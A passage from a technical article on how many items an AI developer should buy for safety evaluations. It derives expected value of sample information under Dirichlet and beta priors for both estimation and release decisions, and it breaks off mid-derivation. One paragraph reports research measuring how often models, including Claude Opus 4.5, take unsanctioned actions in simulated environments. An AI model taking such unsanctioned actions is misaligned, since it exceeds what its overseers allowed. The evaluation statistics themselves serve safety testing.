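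The posterior mean is (αm + n x̄)/(α + n), where m is the prior mean and x̄ is the average score in the sample. Only x̄ is uncertain before the test, so the variance of the posterior mean is [n/(n + α)]² Var(x̄).

To find Var(x̄), the developer needs to know how strongly two items are related before the test. Given that the first item landed in some category, the Dirichlet prior makes the second item behave as if it copied the first with probability 1/(1 + α) and was otherwise a fresh draw from the expected shares. Each score has variance v, so the covariance between any two scores is v/(1 + α). This is also Var(μ), because the only thing two items share is the unknown average. The variance of an average of n such scores is

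Var(x̄) = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)/(1 + α)] = v(n + α) / (n(1 + α)).

Multiplying by [n/(n + α)]² and by k gives the theorem. Fleischhacker and colleagues give a longer derivation, which uses the second moments of the Dirichlet distribution to compute the expected loss before and after the sample. They also define the loss as the squared error in predicting one future outcome instead of the average. This adds the randomness of a single outcome to the loss. No estimate can reduce that part, so it is the same with and without the sample and cancels when one expected loss is subtracted from the other.

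### Scores that are not whole numbers

The published theorem covers whole-number outcomes from 0 to M, such as units of a product sold. Severity scores of 0, 1 and 10 fit this with some categories left empty, but a developer might prefer scores of 0.5, or dollar amounts. The argument about copying does not depend on the values of the scores, so it holds for any of them. In the published proof, the outcome d only multiplies the count or share of its category, so every line remains valid when w_d replaces d. The scores can therefore be fractional or negative, and two categories can have the same score.

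In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use arbitrary weights in the same way. They grade language models' answers into several categories, put a Dirichlet prior on the category shares for each question, and derive the posterior mean and variance of any weighted score. For a single question, their posterior variance is v/(1 + α), computed from the updated counts. They aim to rank models with fewer runs and do not assign a cost to the runs.

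With two categories scored 0 and 1, v equals α₀α₁/α², and the theorem becomes

EVSI(n) = k n α₀α₁ / ((n + α) α² (1 + α)).

This is the known beta-binomial formula, which Fleischhacker and colleagues take from a 1992 paper by Pham-Gia and Turkkan.

Their own worked example is a product that sells between 0 and 5 units per period, with k = 5. The prior gives zero sales a parameter of 10/6 and each other level 1/6, so α = 2.5. The expected number sold is 1 and the expected square is 11/3, which makes v = 8/3. Three observations are then worth

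5 × 3 × (8/3) / (5.5 × 3.5) = 160/77, or about 2.08.

One version of the paper misprints the expected square as 13/3, which would give 2.60. Without data, the expected loss from predicting one period's sales is 13.33, and three observations reduce it to 11.26. Even perfect knowledge of the shares would remove only 3.81, since most of the loss comes from the randomness of a single period.

### The ceiling and the best sample size

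As n grows, EVSI approaches the value of perfect information, k v/(1 + α). A sample of n items provides a fraction n/(n + α) of that value, and Fleischhacker and colleagues call this fraction the sample's efficiency. With α = 50, a sample of 50 items provides half the value of perfect information, 450 items provide 90%, and 950 provide 95%. The stakes and the severity scores don't affect these percentages.

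Evaluators see this flattening in practice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilise after about 20 to 50 runs, and suggests stopping once the estimates are within a desired tolerance. But the flattening alone doesn't determine where to stop. If an inaccurate estimate would have serious consequences and each run uses few resources, it is worth continuing well into the flat part of the curve.

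The best size is where one more item is worth exactly its price s. The slope of EVSI is the ceiling times α/(n + α)², and setting this equal to s gives

n* = √(α k v / ((1 + α)s)) − α.

If this is negative, the developer should buy nothing. That happens when perfect information is worth less than the price of α items, which is $1,000 in the running example.

The quantity αv/(1 + α) in the formula is the variance one item's score would have, on average, if the developer already knew the shares, so it measures how noisy each item is as evidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer found similar factors in their sample-size formulas for other kinds of data. In several cases the factor was again the noise in one observation, but in others it wasn't, and they admitted they could not give it a clear economic meaning.

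A positive n* isn't yet a reason to test. If the test has a fixed cost K, the developer also has to check that EVSI(n*) exceeds K + sn*, and buy nothing if it doesn't. Substituting n* into the net gain simplifies this check. Before fixed costs, the largest possible net gain is

(√ceiling − √(αs))²,

and the test is worth setting up only if K is smaller than that.

### The running example

The $1 million loss scale in the list of inputs covered one product. If ten products of the same size run on the model and all set their monitoring by the same estimate, their losses add up, so k is $10 million and an error of 0.1 wastes $100,000. The running example uses this larger k from here on.

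With v = 1.0131, α = 50 and s = $20, the ceiling is about $198,600 and

n* = √(50 × 10,000,000 × 1.0131 / (51 × 20)) − 50 ≈ 655.

These 655 items cost $13,100 and have an EVSI of about $184,600.

| Items | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $99,300 | $1,000 | $98,300 |
| 200 | $158,900 | $4,000 | $154,900 |
| 450 | $178,800 | $9,000 | $169,800 |
| 655 | $184,600 | $13,100 | $171,500 |
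| 1,000 | $189,200 | $20,000 | $169,200 |
| 2,000 | $193,800 | $40,000 | $153,800 |

The first item is worth about $3,900 and the last about $20. The net gain is nearly flat around its peak, so calculating n* to three digits adds little. A developer who buys 450 or 1,000 items loses only about 1% of the net gain. In general, buying n items instead of n* reduces the net gain by s(n − n*)²/(n + α).

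The other inputs affect the best sample size through a square root. With k at its original $1 million, the best sample is 173 items, worth about $15,400, so a tenfold increase in k raises the best sample size less than fourfold. If each item cost $475, like a paper in PaperBench, the developer should buy 95, about a seventh as many as at $20, but its bill would rise from $13,100 to about $45,100. The severity scores matter more because v depends on their squares. Scoring a serious outcome at 20 instead of 10, with k unchanged, roughly doubles the best sample to 1,346 items.

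All of these values assume that the developer acts on the posterior mean. Many evaluations instead report the raw sample average, which has a higher expected loss, especially in small samples. With 30 items, the expected loss is about $331,000 using the raw average and $124,200 using the posterior mean, compared with $198,600 for running no test and using the prior mean. Under the developer's own prior, the raw average is worse than no test whenever n is smaller than α. With 655 items, its expected loss is only about $1,100 higher than that of the posterior mean. Fleischhacker and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulation of product demand, where the sample average does worse than Bayesian updating at first and then catches up.

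### How much depends on the concentration

The concentration α is the hardest input to defend, so it is worth varying while keeping the expected shares, and therefore v, the same.

| α | Value of perfect information | n* | EVSI | Cost of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,688,500 | 645 | $1,675,500 | $12,900 |
| 50 | $198,600 | 655 | $184,600 | $13,100 |
| 500 | $20,200 | 211 | $6,000 | $4,220 |

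As α increases from 5 to 50, the recommended sample size n* stays between 645 and about 675, while the sample's dollar value changes ninefold.

The formula sets a target for total evidence. Unless α is very small, α/(1 + α) is close to 1, so n* + α is close to √(kv/s), which is about 712 here. The prior counts as α items of evidence, and the developer buys the rest. Raising α from 5 to 50 therefore changes the number to buy only slightly, but a prior worth 500 items leaves only about 200 to buy, and one worth more than about 711 leaves none. The sample's dollar value is more sensitive to α because it depends on how wrong the developer might be without a test. The prior standard deviation of average severity is 0.41 with α = 5 and 0.045 with α = 500.

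A developer who can say only that α is between 5 and 50 knows how many items to buy, but shouldn't quote the EVSI as a measurement. If the developer buys 655 items and α should have been 5, the mistake costs about $3. If α should have been 500, those 655 items are worth about $11,500 and cost $13,100, so the developer would have done better to buy none.

The dollar value still matters when there is a fixed cost. Suppose the test did not exist and would cost $500,000 to build. At α = 5 the developer should build it and run about 650 items, but at α = 50 the developer should not build it, because even perfect information is worth less than $200,000. A developer also needs dollar values to divide a budget between competing evaluations, and choosing α carelessly can lead it to fund the wrong one.

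### What the loss scale stands for

Squared error is used partly because it simplifies the algebra, but it can also approximate the cost of setting monitoring at the wrong level. If total cost is lowest at the right level and changes smoothly on either side, the cost curve is approximately a parabola near that point. A small error then adds very little extra cost, and an error twice as large adds about four times as much.

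Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a loss scale in this way for a firm that runs an AI agent. The firm's weekly loss is the cost per failure times the number of sessions times the probability that a session fails. That probability falls at a diminishing rate as the agent becomes more reliable. Their equivalent of k is the cost per failure times the number of sessions times half the curvature of the failure probability. As in the derivation above, a batch of evaluations is worth this weight times the reduction in posterior variance. This step also requires that the firm can make repairs of any size and that the cost of choosing the wrong repair grows with the square of the mistake. Zhang and Esposito call the result a monitoring rule, not a solution to the firm's full problem, in which repair is expensive and limited.

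In their model too, an evaluation has no value if no repair can respond to it. The closed form does not show this, because it assigns a positive value to every sample as long as k is positive. If the staffing budget is already fixed, k is zero, however large the loss from an error of 0.1 would otherwise have been. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants for a recruitment firm. New scores arrived roughly every two weeks, but the firm changed the production system only three times in five months. They suggest that the firm lacked repair capacity more than information, although a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

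A developer can check whether its losses are roughly proportional to the square of the error. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend working out the loss for a few combinations of estimate and true value, then fitting a convenient curve. If errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 cost about $25,000, $100,000 and $400,000, squared loss with a k of $10 million fits well. If the same errors cost $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, the loss is proportional to the error itself and the theorem does not apply.

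The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer k from a sample size. With this prior, a developer who routinely buys 300 items at $20 each is behaving as if k were about $2.5 million, so misjudging average severity by 0.1 would cost about $25,000. If that figure seems far too low, the usual sample of 300 items is far too small.

### Where squared error gives the wrong answer

A release decision depends on whether the model's rate of serious outcomes is above or below the break-even rate, which squared error does not take into account. Suppose a test corrects the estimated rate from 3% to 2%. Average severity changes by 0.1, so the correction is worth $100,000 under squared error, but the developer in the running example would hold the model either way. A correction from 0.6% to 0.4% is worth only $4,000 under squared error, but it crosses the break-even rate of 0.5%, and releasing a model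 with a true rate of 0.4% is worth $100,000 more than holding it. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs a different loss function, which can lead to a very different sample.

Averaging the scores also hides how often serious outcomes occur. A model with 13% borderline outcomes and no serious ones has an average severity of 0.13, and so does a model with 1.3% serious outcomes and no borderline ones. The first is far below the break-even rate and the second is well above it. Applying a single k to a single average reduces an evaluation to one metric, and Mougan and colleagues argue that a single metric can't be the basis for comparing evaluations because the information an evaluation provides has several dimensions.

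Squared error also treats an underestimate like an overestimate of the same size. Raiffa and Schlaifer analyse an alternative in which the loss is proportional to the error but has a different rate on each side. If each unit of underestimation costs k_u and each unit of overestimation costs k_o, the best estimate is the point that the true value falls below with probability k_u/(k_u + k_o). For the rate of serious outcomes in the running example, this makes a large difference:

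| Loss | Best estimate before testing |
|---|---|
| Proportional, both directions equally costly | 0.46% |
| Squared error | 1% |
| Proportional, underestimates four times as costly | 1.65% |

All three figures come from the same prior. A developer who thinks that underestimates do more damage than overestimates should act on the last one. With two categories, a computer can value a sample under this loss by adding up the expected losses over the n + 1 possible counts. This is quick but gives no formula for the best n.

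For a rate, Raiffa and Schlaifer often prefer a loss based on relative error, because a mistake of half a percentage point matters more when the true rate is 0.1% than when it is 10%. This makes the loss appealing for rare failures, but under the running prior it gives a usable estimate only after the developer has seen at least two serious outcomes. Until then, rates near zero have so much weight that any positive estimate has an infinite expected relative squared error, and the estimate with the lowest expected loss is zero.

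### Where it is good enough

Besides staffing, squared error suits other decisions about how much to do or set aside, such as what share of conversations people review or how large a reserve to hold for compensation. Fleischhacker and colleagues extend their theorem to a firm that learns while it operates and can revise its plan once, on a date it sets in advance. If there are J periods with one observation in each, the best time to revise is after √(α(J + α)) − α periods. For example, a developer who reviews one randomly chosen conversation a day for 100 days, with α = 50, should revise its monitoring after day 37. The stakes affect whether the revision is worth its cost, but they don't change the best time to make it.

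Public reporting is another reasonable use. Regulators, customers and researchers will use a published severity estimate in many ways, and the developer can't write down a loss for each. For such multipurpose estimates, Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest choosing an exchange rate between posterior variance and the cost of sampling, which k provides. They also suggest publishing the whole posterior distribution after sampling, so that each reader can derive the estimate that fits their own decision.

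Developers often publish their results to support a claim, though. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes how AI laboratories compare harm rates with earlier versions or set thresholds, then present the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. It argues that a laboratory can compute in advance how large an evaluation must be to support a given claim. Squared error doesn't take that requirement into account. If the developer wants to state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of outcomes are serious, 655 items are enough only if none of them produces a serious outcome. The chance of that is 26% under the running prior, and only about half even for a model with a true rate of 0.1%. A developer who needs to make that claim should choose a sample size that is likely to support it.

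Squared error also works when a developer wants to track a changing quantity over time and has no single threshold in mind. The developer must then also decide how often to test. In the approximation by Zhang and Esposito, the best interval between batches is √(2c/(κq)), where c is the cost of a batch, κ is their weekly loss scale and q is the variance that unexplained changes add each week. Quadrupling q halves the interval. They could not compute the best interval for the interviewing agent because they observed neither the cost of a batch nor the loss scale. They did estimate that after about five weeks without testing, uncertainty about the agent's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they saw after a software release. This estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

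In their data, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw trend flattened although the agent was getting better. The theorem assumes every score is correct, so it would give extra items from a new, stricter reviewer the same value as any others, even though scoring more items would not remove the effect of that reviewer's strictness.

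## The value of a sample when the choice is to release or hold

In the running example, release is worth $500,000 − $100 million × θ, where θ is the rate of serious outcomes, so the break-even rate θ* is 0.5%. Borderline outcomes don't affect this payoff, so the developer can merge them with the safe ones. Merging categories in a Dirichlet distribution adds their parameters, so the prior for θ is Beta(0.5, 49.5), which has a mean of 1%. Because this mean is above the break-even rate, the developer holds by default, and a test has value only if its results could justify release.

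### The exact sum

After n items with x serious outcomes, the expected rate is (0.5 + x)/(50 + n). The payoff is a straight line in θ, so this expected rate is all the developer needs to choose an action. It releases if the expected rate is below 0.5% and holds otherwise. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

EVSI(n) = $100 million × Σ P(x) × [0.005 − (0.5 + x)/(50 + n)],

where the sum runs from x = 0 to the largest count that still permits release. P(x) is the beta-binomial probability of x serious outcomes, which is the Dirichlet-multinomial formula with two categories. Raiffa and Schlaifer derive the same sum for accepting or rejecting a lot of parts.

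With 300 items, only two results lead to release:

| Serious outcomes in 300 items | Probability | Expected rate afterward | Value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6% | 0.14% | $357,100 (release) |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.43% | $71,400 (release) |
| 2 or more | 46.3% | 0.71% or more | $0 (hold) |

Weighting the values by their probabilities gives an EVSI of about $145,700. The developer would release after one serious outcome in 300, because the expected number under the prior was about three.

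### Why the first 50 items are worth nothing

The best possible result is a clean run, meaning one with no serious outcomes. If the serious category has parameter a, a clean run lowers its expected rate to a/(α + n). That is below the break-even rate only if

n > a/θ* − α.

Here the threshold is 0.5/0.005 − 50 = 50 items. With 50 items or fewer, no result could lead the developer to release, so EVSI is zero. The 51st item raises EVSI to about $3,470. If the break-even rate were 0.01%, the threshold would be 4,950 items, and the developer would have to spend $99,000 before any result could change the decision.

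Under squared error, by contrast, the first item is the most valuable because every result moves the estimate a little. A small movement doesn't necessarily change a choice between two actions. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that with finitely many actions, each action is best over a region of beliefs. If the prior lies inside one of these regions, information that barely moves it has no value.

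Economists have studied this pattern since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. In *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2000) summarise the result that the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, so its returns must increase over some range unless the information is useless. The original result assumed finitely many states of the world and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives sufficient conditions for it in a more general setting.

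Whitmeyer's own result limits how far the pattern extends. Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far beliefs are expected to move, and for each amount picks the experiment most useful for the decision. On this measure, even the first bit of information has positive value, and returns never increase. The proof relies on choosing between experiments at random. For example, a developer that tosses a coin and runs 100 items on heads and none on tails will run 50 items on average. Its expected gain is about $47,900, while the expected gain from a fixed sample of 50 is zero.

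This matters when a budget has to cover several models. Suppose a developer has ten models like the one in the example, with unrelated failure rates, and a budget for 500 items in total. Testing five of the models on 100 items each is worth about $479,000, while testing all ten on 50 items each is worth nothing.

For a developer whose default is release, by contrast, failures can change the decision, and a single failure is strong evidence. The developer that bears only $200 of the harm from each serious outcome, for example, has a break-even rate of 2.5%. One serious outcome on the first item would raise the expected rate to 2.9% and reverse its decision. Testing that first item is worth about $880.

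Even with release as the default, a small sample can be worthless if the break-even rate is far above the prior mean. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a lot of 500 radio potentiometers with an expected defect rate of 2.5% and a break-even rate of 9.26%. Perfect information is worth only 2.72 times the cost of inspecting one part, so inspecting three or more would cost more than it could be worth. If the buyer inspected two and both were defective, the expected rate would rise only to 7.1% and the buyer would still accept the lot, so the best sample size is zero.

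### The best sample size

| Items | Most serious outcomes that permit release | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None: always hold | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 100 | 0 | $95,700 | $2,000 | $93,700 |
| 300 | 1 | $145,700 | $6,000 | $139,700 |
| 739 | 3 | $164,200 | $14,780 | $149,500 |
| 1,000 | 4 | $167,600 | $20,000 | $147,600 |

The best sample size is 739 items, which provides 92% of the $178,000 that perfect information would be worth. No formula gives the best size directly, so Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) recommend computing the net gain for each n in turn, which a spreadsheet can now do.

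The search has to continue past the first peak in net gain, because EVSI repeatedly rises and then levels off as the sample grows. The largest number of serious outcomes that still permits release goes up by one every 1/θ* items, here at 50, 250, 450, 650 and so on. Just before each of these points, an extra item is worth almost nothing, but its value jumps just after. For example, the 250th item is worth nothing and the 251st about $281. At $20 per item, the net gain has five peaks, at 234, 411, 579, 739 and 893 items. A search that stopped at the first would give up about $19,000. The last three peaks are within about $1,100 of each other, so the choice among them hardly matters.

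Suppose the developer has budgeted for 739 items and is considering a 740th. The extra item changes the decision only if exactly three of the first 739 are serious, which has a probability of 6.5%, and the 740th is serious too, which then has a probability of 0.44%. In that case, the developer holds the model and avoids an expected loss of $69,600 from releasing it. Multiplying the two probabilities by this loss gives the value of the extra item, which is just under its $20 price.

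Many organisations would be uncomfortable releasing a model after three serious outcomes and might insist on a clean run. Under that rule, a larger test can be worth less:

| Items | Value if up to the best number of serious outcomes is allowed | Value if only a clean run permits release |
|---|---|---|
| 234 | $135,100 | $135,100 |
| 739 | $164,200 | $109,100 |
| 1,000 | $167,600 | $98,000 |

The more items a developer runs, the more likely even a good model is to fail at least one. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that if the acceptance number is fixed, the cost of taking too many observations is "worse than wasted". A developer with a zero-tolerance rule should buy 234 items. If it wants a larger test with the same rule, its real break-even rate is probably lower than the one it wrote down, and it should correct the payoffs.

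The concentration α also matters more here than it does for an estimate. Keeping the expected rate at 1%:

| α | Clean items needed before release | Value of perfect information | Best sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | $404,000 | 310 |
| 50 | 51 | $178,000 | 739 |
| 500 | 501 | $12,200 | 0 |

With squared error, the best sample size was nearly the same at α = 5 and α = 50. Here it more than doubles between those values, then drops to zero at α = 500. Raiffa and Schlaifer explain the first change. A very spread-out prior implies that the true rate is probably far from the break-even rate, so a small sample can show which side it is on. At α = 500 the developer is already fairly sure that the rate is too high. The first 500 items would cost $10,000 and could not change its decision, and the possible gain from a larger sample is too small to justify the cost.

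### The normal approximation

If the posterior mean were normally distributed, EVSI would have a simple formula. Before the test, the posterior mean has an expected value of 1% and a standard deviation of

σₙ = 0.01393 × √(n/(n + 50)),

where 0.01393 is the standard deviation of the prior. The approximation is

EVSI(n) ≈ $100 million × σₙ × L(0.005/σₙ), with L(u) = φ(u) − u[1 − Φ(u)].

L is the unit normal loss integral, the average amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds u, counting zero when it doesn't. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The 0.005 in the formula is the distance between the prior mean and the break-even rate. For 300 items, σₙ is 0.0129, u is 0.388 and L(u) is 0.2347, so the formula gives about $303,000, which is more than twice the exact value.

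| Items | Exact EVSI | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $192,600 |
| 100 | $95,700 | $247,000 |
| 300 | $145,700 | $302,800 |
| 1,000 | $167,600 | $328,700 |
| Perfect information | $178,000 | $341,200 |

The approximation fails because a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation puts 24% of its probability on negative rates of serious outcomes. These rates are impossible, and release would look most profitable at them. For a 50-item test, the approximation gives a 31% chance that the expected rate will end up below 0.5%, although no result of the test can bring it that low.

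A larger sample does not fix this, because as n grows, the distribution of the posterior mean approaches the prior, which is heavily skewed. Raiffa and Schlaifer therefore warn against a normal approximation unless the prior is normal. For large samples, they suggest a beta distribution with the correct mean and variance. This approximation gives about $161,000 at 300 items, which is 10% too high, but it still gives about $105,000 at 50 items.

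Surprisingly, the normal approximation is good at finding the best sample size. It gives about 770 items when the optimum is 739, and buying the larger sample loses only about $100 of net gain. Raiffa and Schlaifer found the same in examples from industrial inspection. For a batch of floor-polisher spindles, the approximation gave 39 items when the optimum was 32, which still achieved 97.6% of the maximum net gain. For toughened bus windows, it gave 7 instead of 8 and achieved 99.1%.

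Their explanation is that the best n depends on how fast EVSI grows, not on how large it is. At every sample size, a test's value to someone who would otherwise hold differs by the same amount from its value to someone who would otherwise release. An approximation that is roughly right for one therefore has roughly the right slope for both. They had not studied the question systematically and offered this as a partial explanation.

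A developer can therefore use the normal formula to decide where to start searching, but not whether to test at all. If the test would cost $200,000 to build, the normal formula gives a net gain of over $100,000. Under the exact calculation, even perfect information is worth less than $200,000, so the test isn't worth building.

### When several categories affect the payoff

Suppose instead that a borderline outcome does $100 of harm and a serious one $1,000, and that the $5 benefit per use doesn't already account for either. Release is then worth $500,000 − $10 million × μ, where μ is average severity on the 0, 1 and 10 scale. The break-even severity is 0.05 and the prior mean is 0.13, so the default is still to hold. A clean run, which now means one with no borderline or serious outcomes, justifies release after more than 80 items. With one borderline outcome, it takes more than 100 items,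 and with one serious outcome, more than 280.

The developer can no longer merge categories, so the exact sum runs over every possible set of counts. With K categories there are (n + K − 1)!/(n!(K − 1)!) of them:

| Items | 3 categories | 6 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,151 | 97 million |
| 300 | 45,451 | 21 billion |
| 739 | 274,170 | 1.9 trillion |

Any computer can easily list every possible result with three categories. With six, there are too many to list at the sample sizes that matter, but the developer seldom needs them all. When the default is to hold, only results that lead to release add anything to the sum. With three categories and 300 items, these are the 12 results with a total severity score of 10 or less.

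A program can also avoid the listing if the scores are whole numbers. The Dirichlet-multinomial probability is a constant multiplied by one factor for each category, so the program can add the categories one at a time, tracking only how many items it has used and their total score. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories.

### Sizing a test by the strength of its evidence

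A different approach asks how much a clean run should change someone's mind. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unsafe model with harm rate p and an acceptable model with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the probability of seeing it from the unsafe model divided by the probability of seeing it from the acceptable one:

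[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten. Kaur derives the required ratio from how bad each of the two errors is. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the prior odds of unsafe to acceptable are O₀, then release is justified once the ratio falls to 1/(L × O₀). With even prior odds and L = 10, that is 0.1.

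At a harm rate of 1%, each clean item changes the log of the ratio by ln(0.99/0.995) = −0.00504. A tenfold update requires a total change of ln(0.1) = −2.303, which takes 457.1 clean items, or 458 after rounding up.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean items for a tenfold update | Cost at $20 per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | $9,160 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | $92,040 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | $920,980 |

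Kaur's arithmetic is right, and dividing 4.6 by the harm rate is a good shortcut. But these are the sizes a clean run would need, and even the acceptable model in each row has only a 10% chance of producing one. A developer that bought 458 items and accepted only a clean result would reject nine in ten acceptable models.

The answer also depends heavily on which two rates the developer compares. In the running example, a model with a rate of 0.5% breaks even. If that is the lower rate, delaying the model costs nothing, so L is infinite and no amount of evidence would justify release. If the developer compares 1% with 0.1% instead, releasing the worse model loses $500,000 and delaying the better one forgoes $400,000. L is then 1.25, and with even odds 25 clean items justify release. The beta prior covers every rate, so the developer doesn't have to choose two, and release then requires 51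 clean items.

Kaur also shows that one failure can be weaker evidence than a clean run, and can even count in the model's favour. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. In the running example, one serious outcome in 300 items also permits release.

A run with no failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which requires neither a prior nor payoffs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

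*Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how often models take unsanctioned actions in simulated environments, though some of these actions may reflect confusion about the task instead of bad intent. Claude Opus 4.5 took none in 503 samples from one environment and none in 400 from another, so the rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.60% and 0.75% on its rates there. In a third environment, it took such actions in 344 of 2,420 samples, or 14%. A clean run in one environment is therefore weak evidence about the rate in another.

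If the running example's test produced 503 clean items, the bound of 0.6% would still be above the break-even rate. A regulator that required the bound to be below 0.5% would refuse release. The developer would expect a rate of 0.09% and value release at about $410,000. They disagree because the regulator judges by the highest rate that is still plausible, while the developer averages over all rates.

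For the running example, the different rules give:

| Question | Items |
|---|---|
| How long must a clean run be to make release the better choice? | 51 |
| How long must it be to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by ten to one? | 458 |
| How long must it be to bound the rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence? | 598 |
| How many items should the developer buy? | 739 |

The first answer is the minimum for the developer's own decision, but it is a weak basis for release. After 51 clean items, there is still a 32% chance that the true rate is above break-even, and the expected gain from release is only about $5,000. The second and third answers are about what a clean result would prove to someone else. The last answer doesn't require a clean run.

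### Rare catastrophic harm

The more harm a serious outcome does, the lower the break-even rate and the longer the run of clean items needed to justify release. With everything else in the running example unchanged:

| Harm per serious outcome | Break-even rate | Clean items needed before release | Their cost | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5% | 51 | $1,020 | $178,000 |
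| $10,000 | 0.05% | 951 | $19,020 | $59,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 4,951 | $99,020 | $26,400 |
| $1 million | 0.0005% | 99,951 | $2 million | $5,900 |

If each serious outcome does $10,000 of harm, the best sample is about 1,630 items. Its net gain is only about $2,100, so a set-up cost above that would rule out testing. At $50,000 of harm per outcome, the developer should hold without testing. At $1 million, no result from a test of ordinary size could justify release. After 5,000 items with no serious outcomes, the developer would still expect about ten in 100,000 uses, or $9.9 million of harm against a benefit of $500,000.

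The number of uses can reverse this conclusion. It multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it also multiplies the value of information, without changing the break-even rate. If the model with $50,000 of harm per serious outcome were used 100 million times instead of 100,000, perfect information would be worth $26.4 million. A test of 50,000 items would cost $1 million and be worth about $24.4 million. A developer planning a wide release can therefore justify tests that would cost more than they are worth for a small release.

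All of these figures depend on the part of the prior near zero, where there are almost no data. The threshold for a clean run is α × (m/θ* − 1), where m is the expected rate. Suppose two experts expect a catastrophic outcome once in 10,000 uses, and the break-even rate is one in 100,000. The first expert's prior is Beta(0.5, 4999.5) and the second's is Beta(0.005, 49.995). The first would need more than 45,000 clean items before releasing the model, and the second more than 450.

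The second expert has largely assumed that the failure rate is tiny by using a very small parameter, as in the earlier example with a fourth, catastrophic category. The second expert's prior puts a 95% probability on the true rate being below one in a million, compared with 8% under the first expert's. A few hundred clean items rule out most of the remaining chance of frequent failure, but the belief that the rate is otherwise tiny comes from the prior. The test can't show which expert is right, since the first gives a 96% chance of a clean run of 450 items and the second 99%. If a short clean run seems to justify accepting a catastrophic risk, the developer should check whether the prior has such a small parameter.

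Kaur reaches a similar limit without a prior. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent items, and the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run with no harmful results cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur concludes that the case for safety must then rest on evidence other than benchmarks. The developer could also count a more common event, for example by using a stricter grader that flags partial failures as well. Testing with skilled attackers can also help if they succeed far more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones, but each whole campaign then counts as one trial.

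Rare failures occur at the scale of real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models up to 10,000 times each. A single answer per request revealed few harmful outputs, but for every model, the number of requests that produced at least one harmful output kept rising with more samples. Comparing models by this number could also change which one looked safer.

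Some methods estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to occur by chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses successive conditioning, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method finds a severity level that about one response in ten exceeds, searches among the inputs that produce those responses for a higher level that one in ten exceeds, and repeats this until it reaches the behaviour in question. Four such steps reach a probability of one in 10,000. The experiments cover very long outputs and degenerate repetition, which have a natural scale from mild to severe. The method doesn't work for a catastrophic failure with no milder version, because there are no intermediate levels to condition on. The results are also not independent draws from the original distribution, so a developer can't add them to the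 beta prior as ordinary counts.

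## Correcting for related items and repeated runs

The calculations so far treat every item as an independent draw, but benchmark items rarely are. An author may write one template and fill it with fifty chemicals, or paraphrase one prompt ten times. Reading tests include several questions about the same passage. Evaluators also run the same prompt several times because a model's responses vary. In all these cases the results tend to be correlated, so a model that fails one version of an item will probably fail the next.

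*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all responses to them as a single unit. For some of its data, counting each response separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. According to the paper, this mistake is hard to catch because the estimate stays the same and only the interval around it narrows.

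### The design effect

Suppose n items come in families of m, and that for any given model, two items from the same family have correlation ρ. Each item is then correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula for this design effect, D, is traced by *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, to the survey statistician Kish. With families of 25 items and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, D is 3.4, so an average over 500 items is about as precise as one over 147 independent items.

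The formula assumes families of equal size. If sizes differ, m should be the family size averaged over items, so that each family counts in proportion to its size. For example, when 500 items form one family of 120 and 19 families of 20, the mean family size is 25, but the correct m is 44 and the design effect is 5.3.

### A more stubborn prior

In the derivation for squared error, only the sampling variance of the average changes. For n related items, it is now αvD/((1 + α)n). The prior variance of average severity is still v/(1 + α), and the noise in one item's score still has variance αv/(1 + α).

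The developer's estimate combines the prior mean with the sample average. If the sample average gets weight b, the expected squared error is

(1 − b)² × v/(1 + α) + b² × αvD/((1 + α)n).

This is smallest when b = n/(n + αD). The sample then removes a fraction b of the prior variance, and its value is

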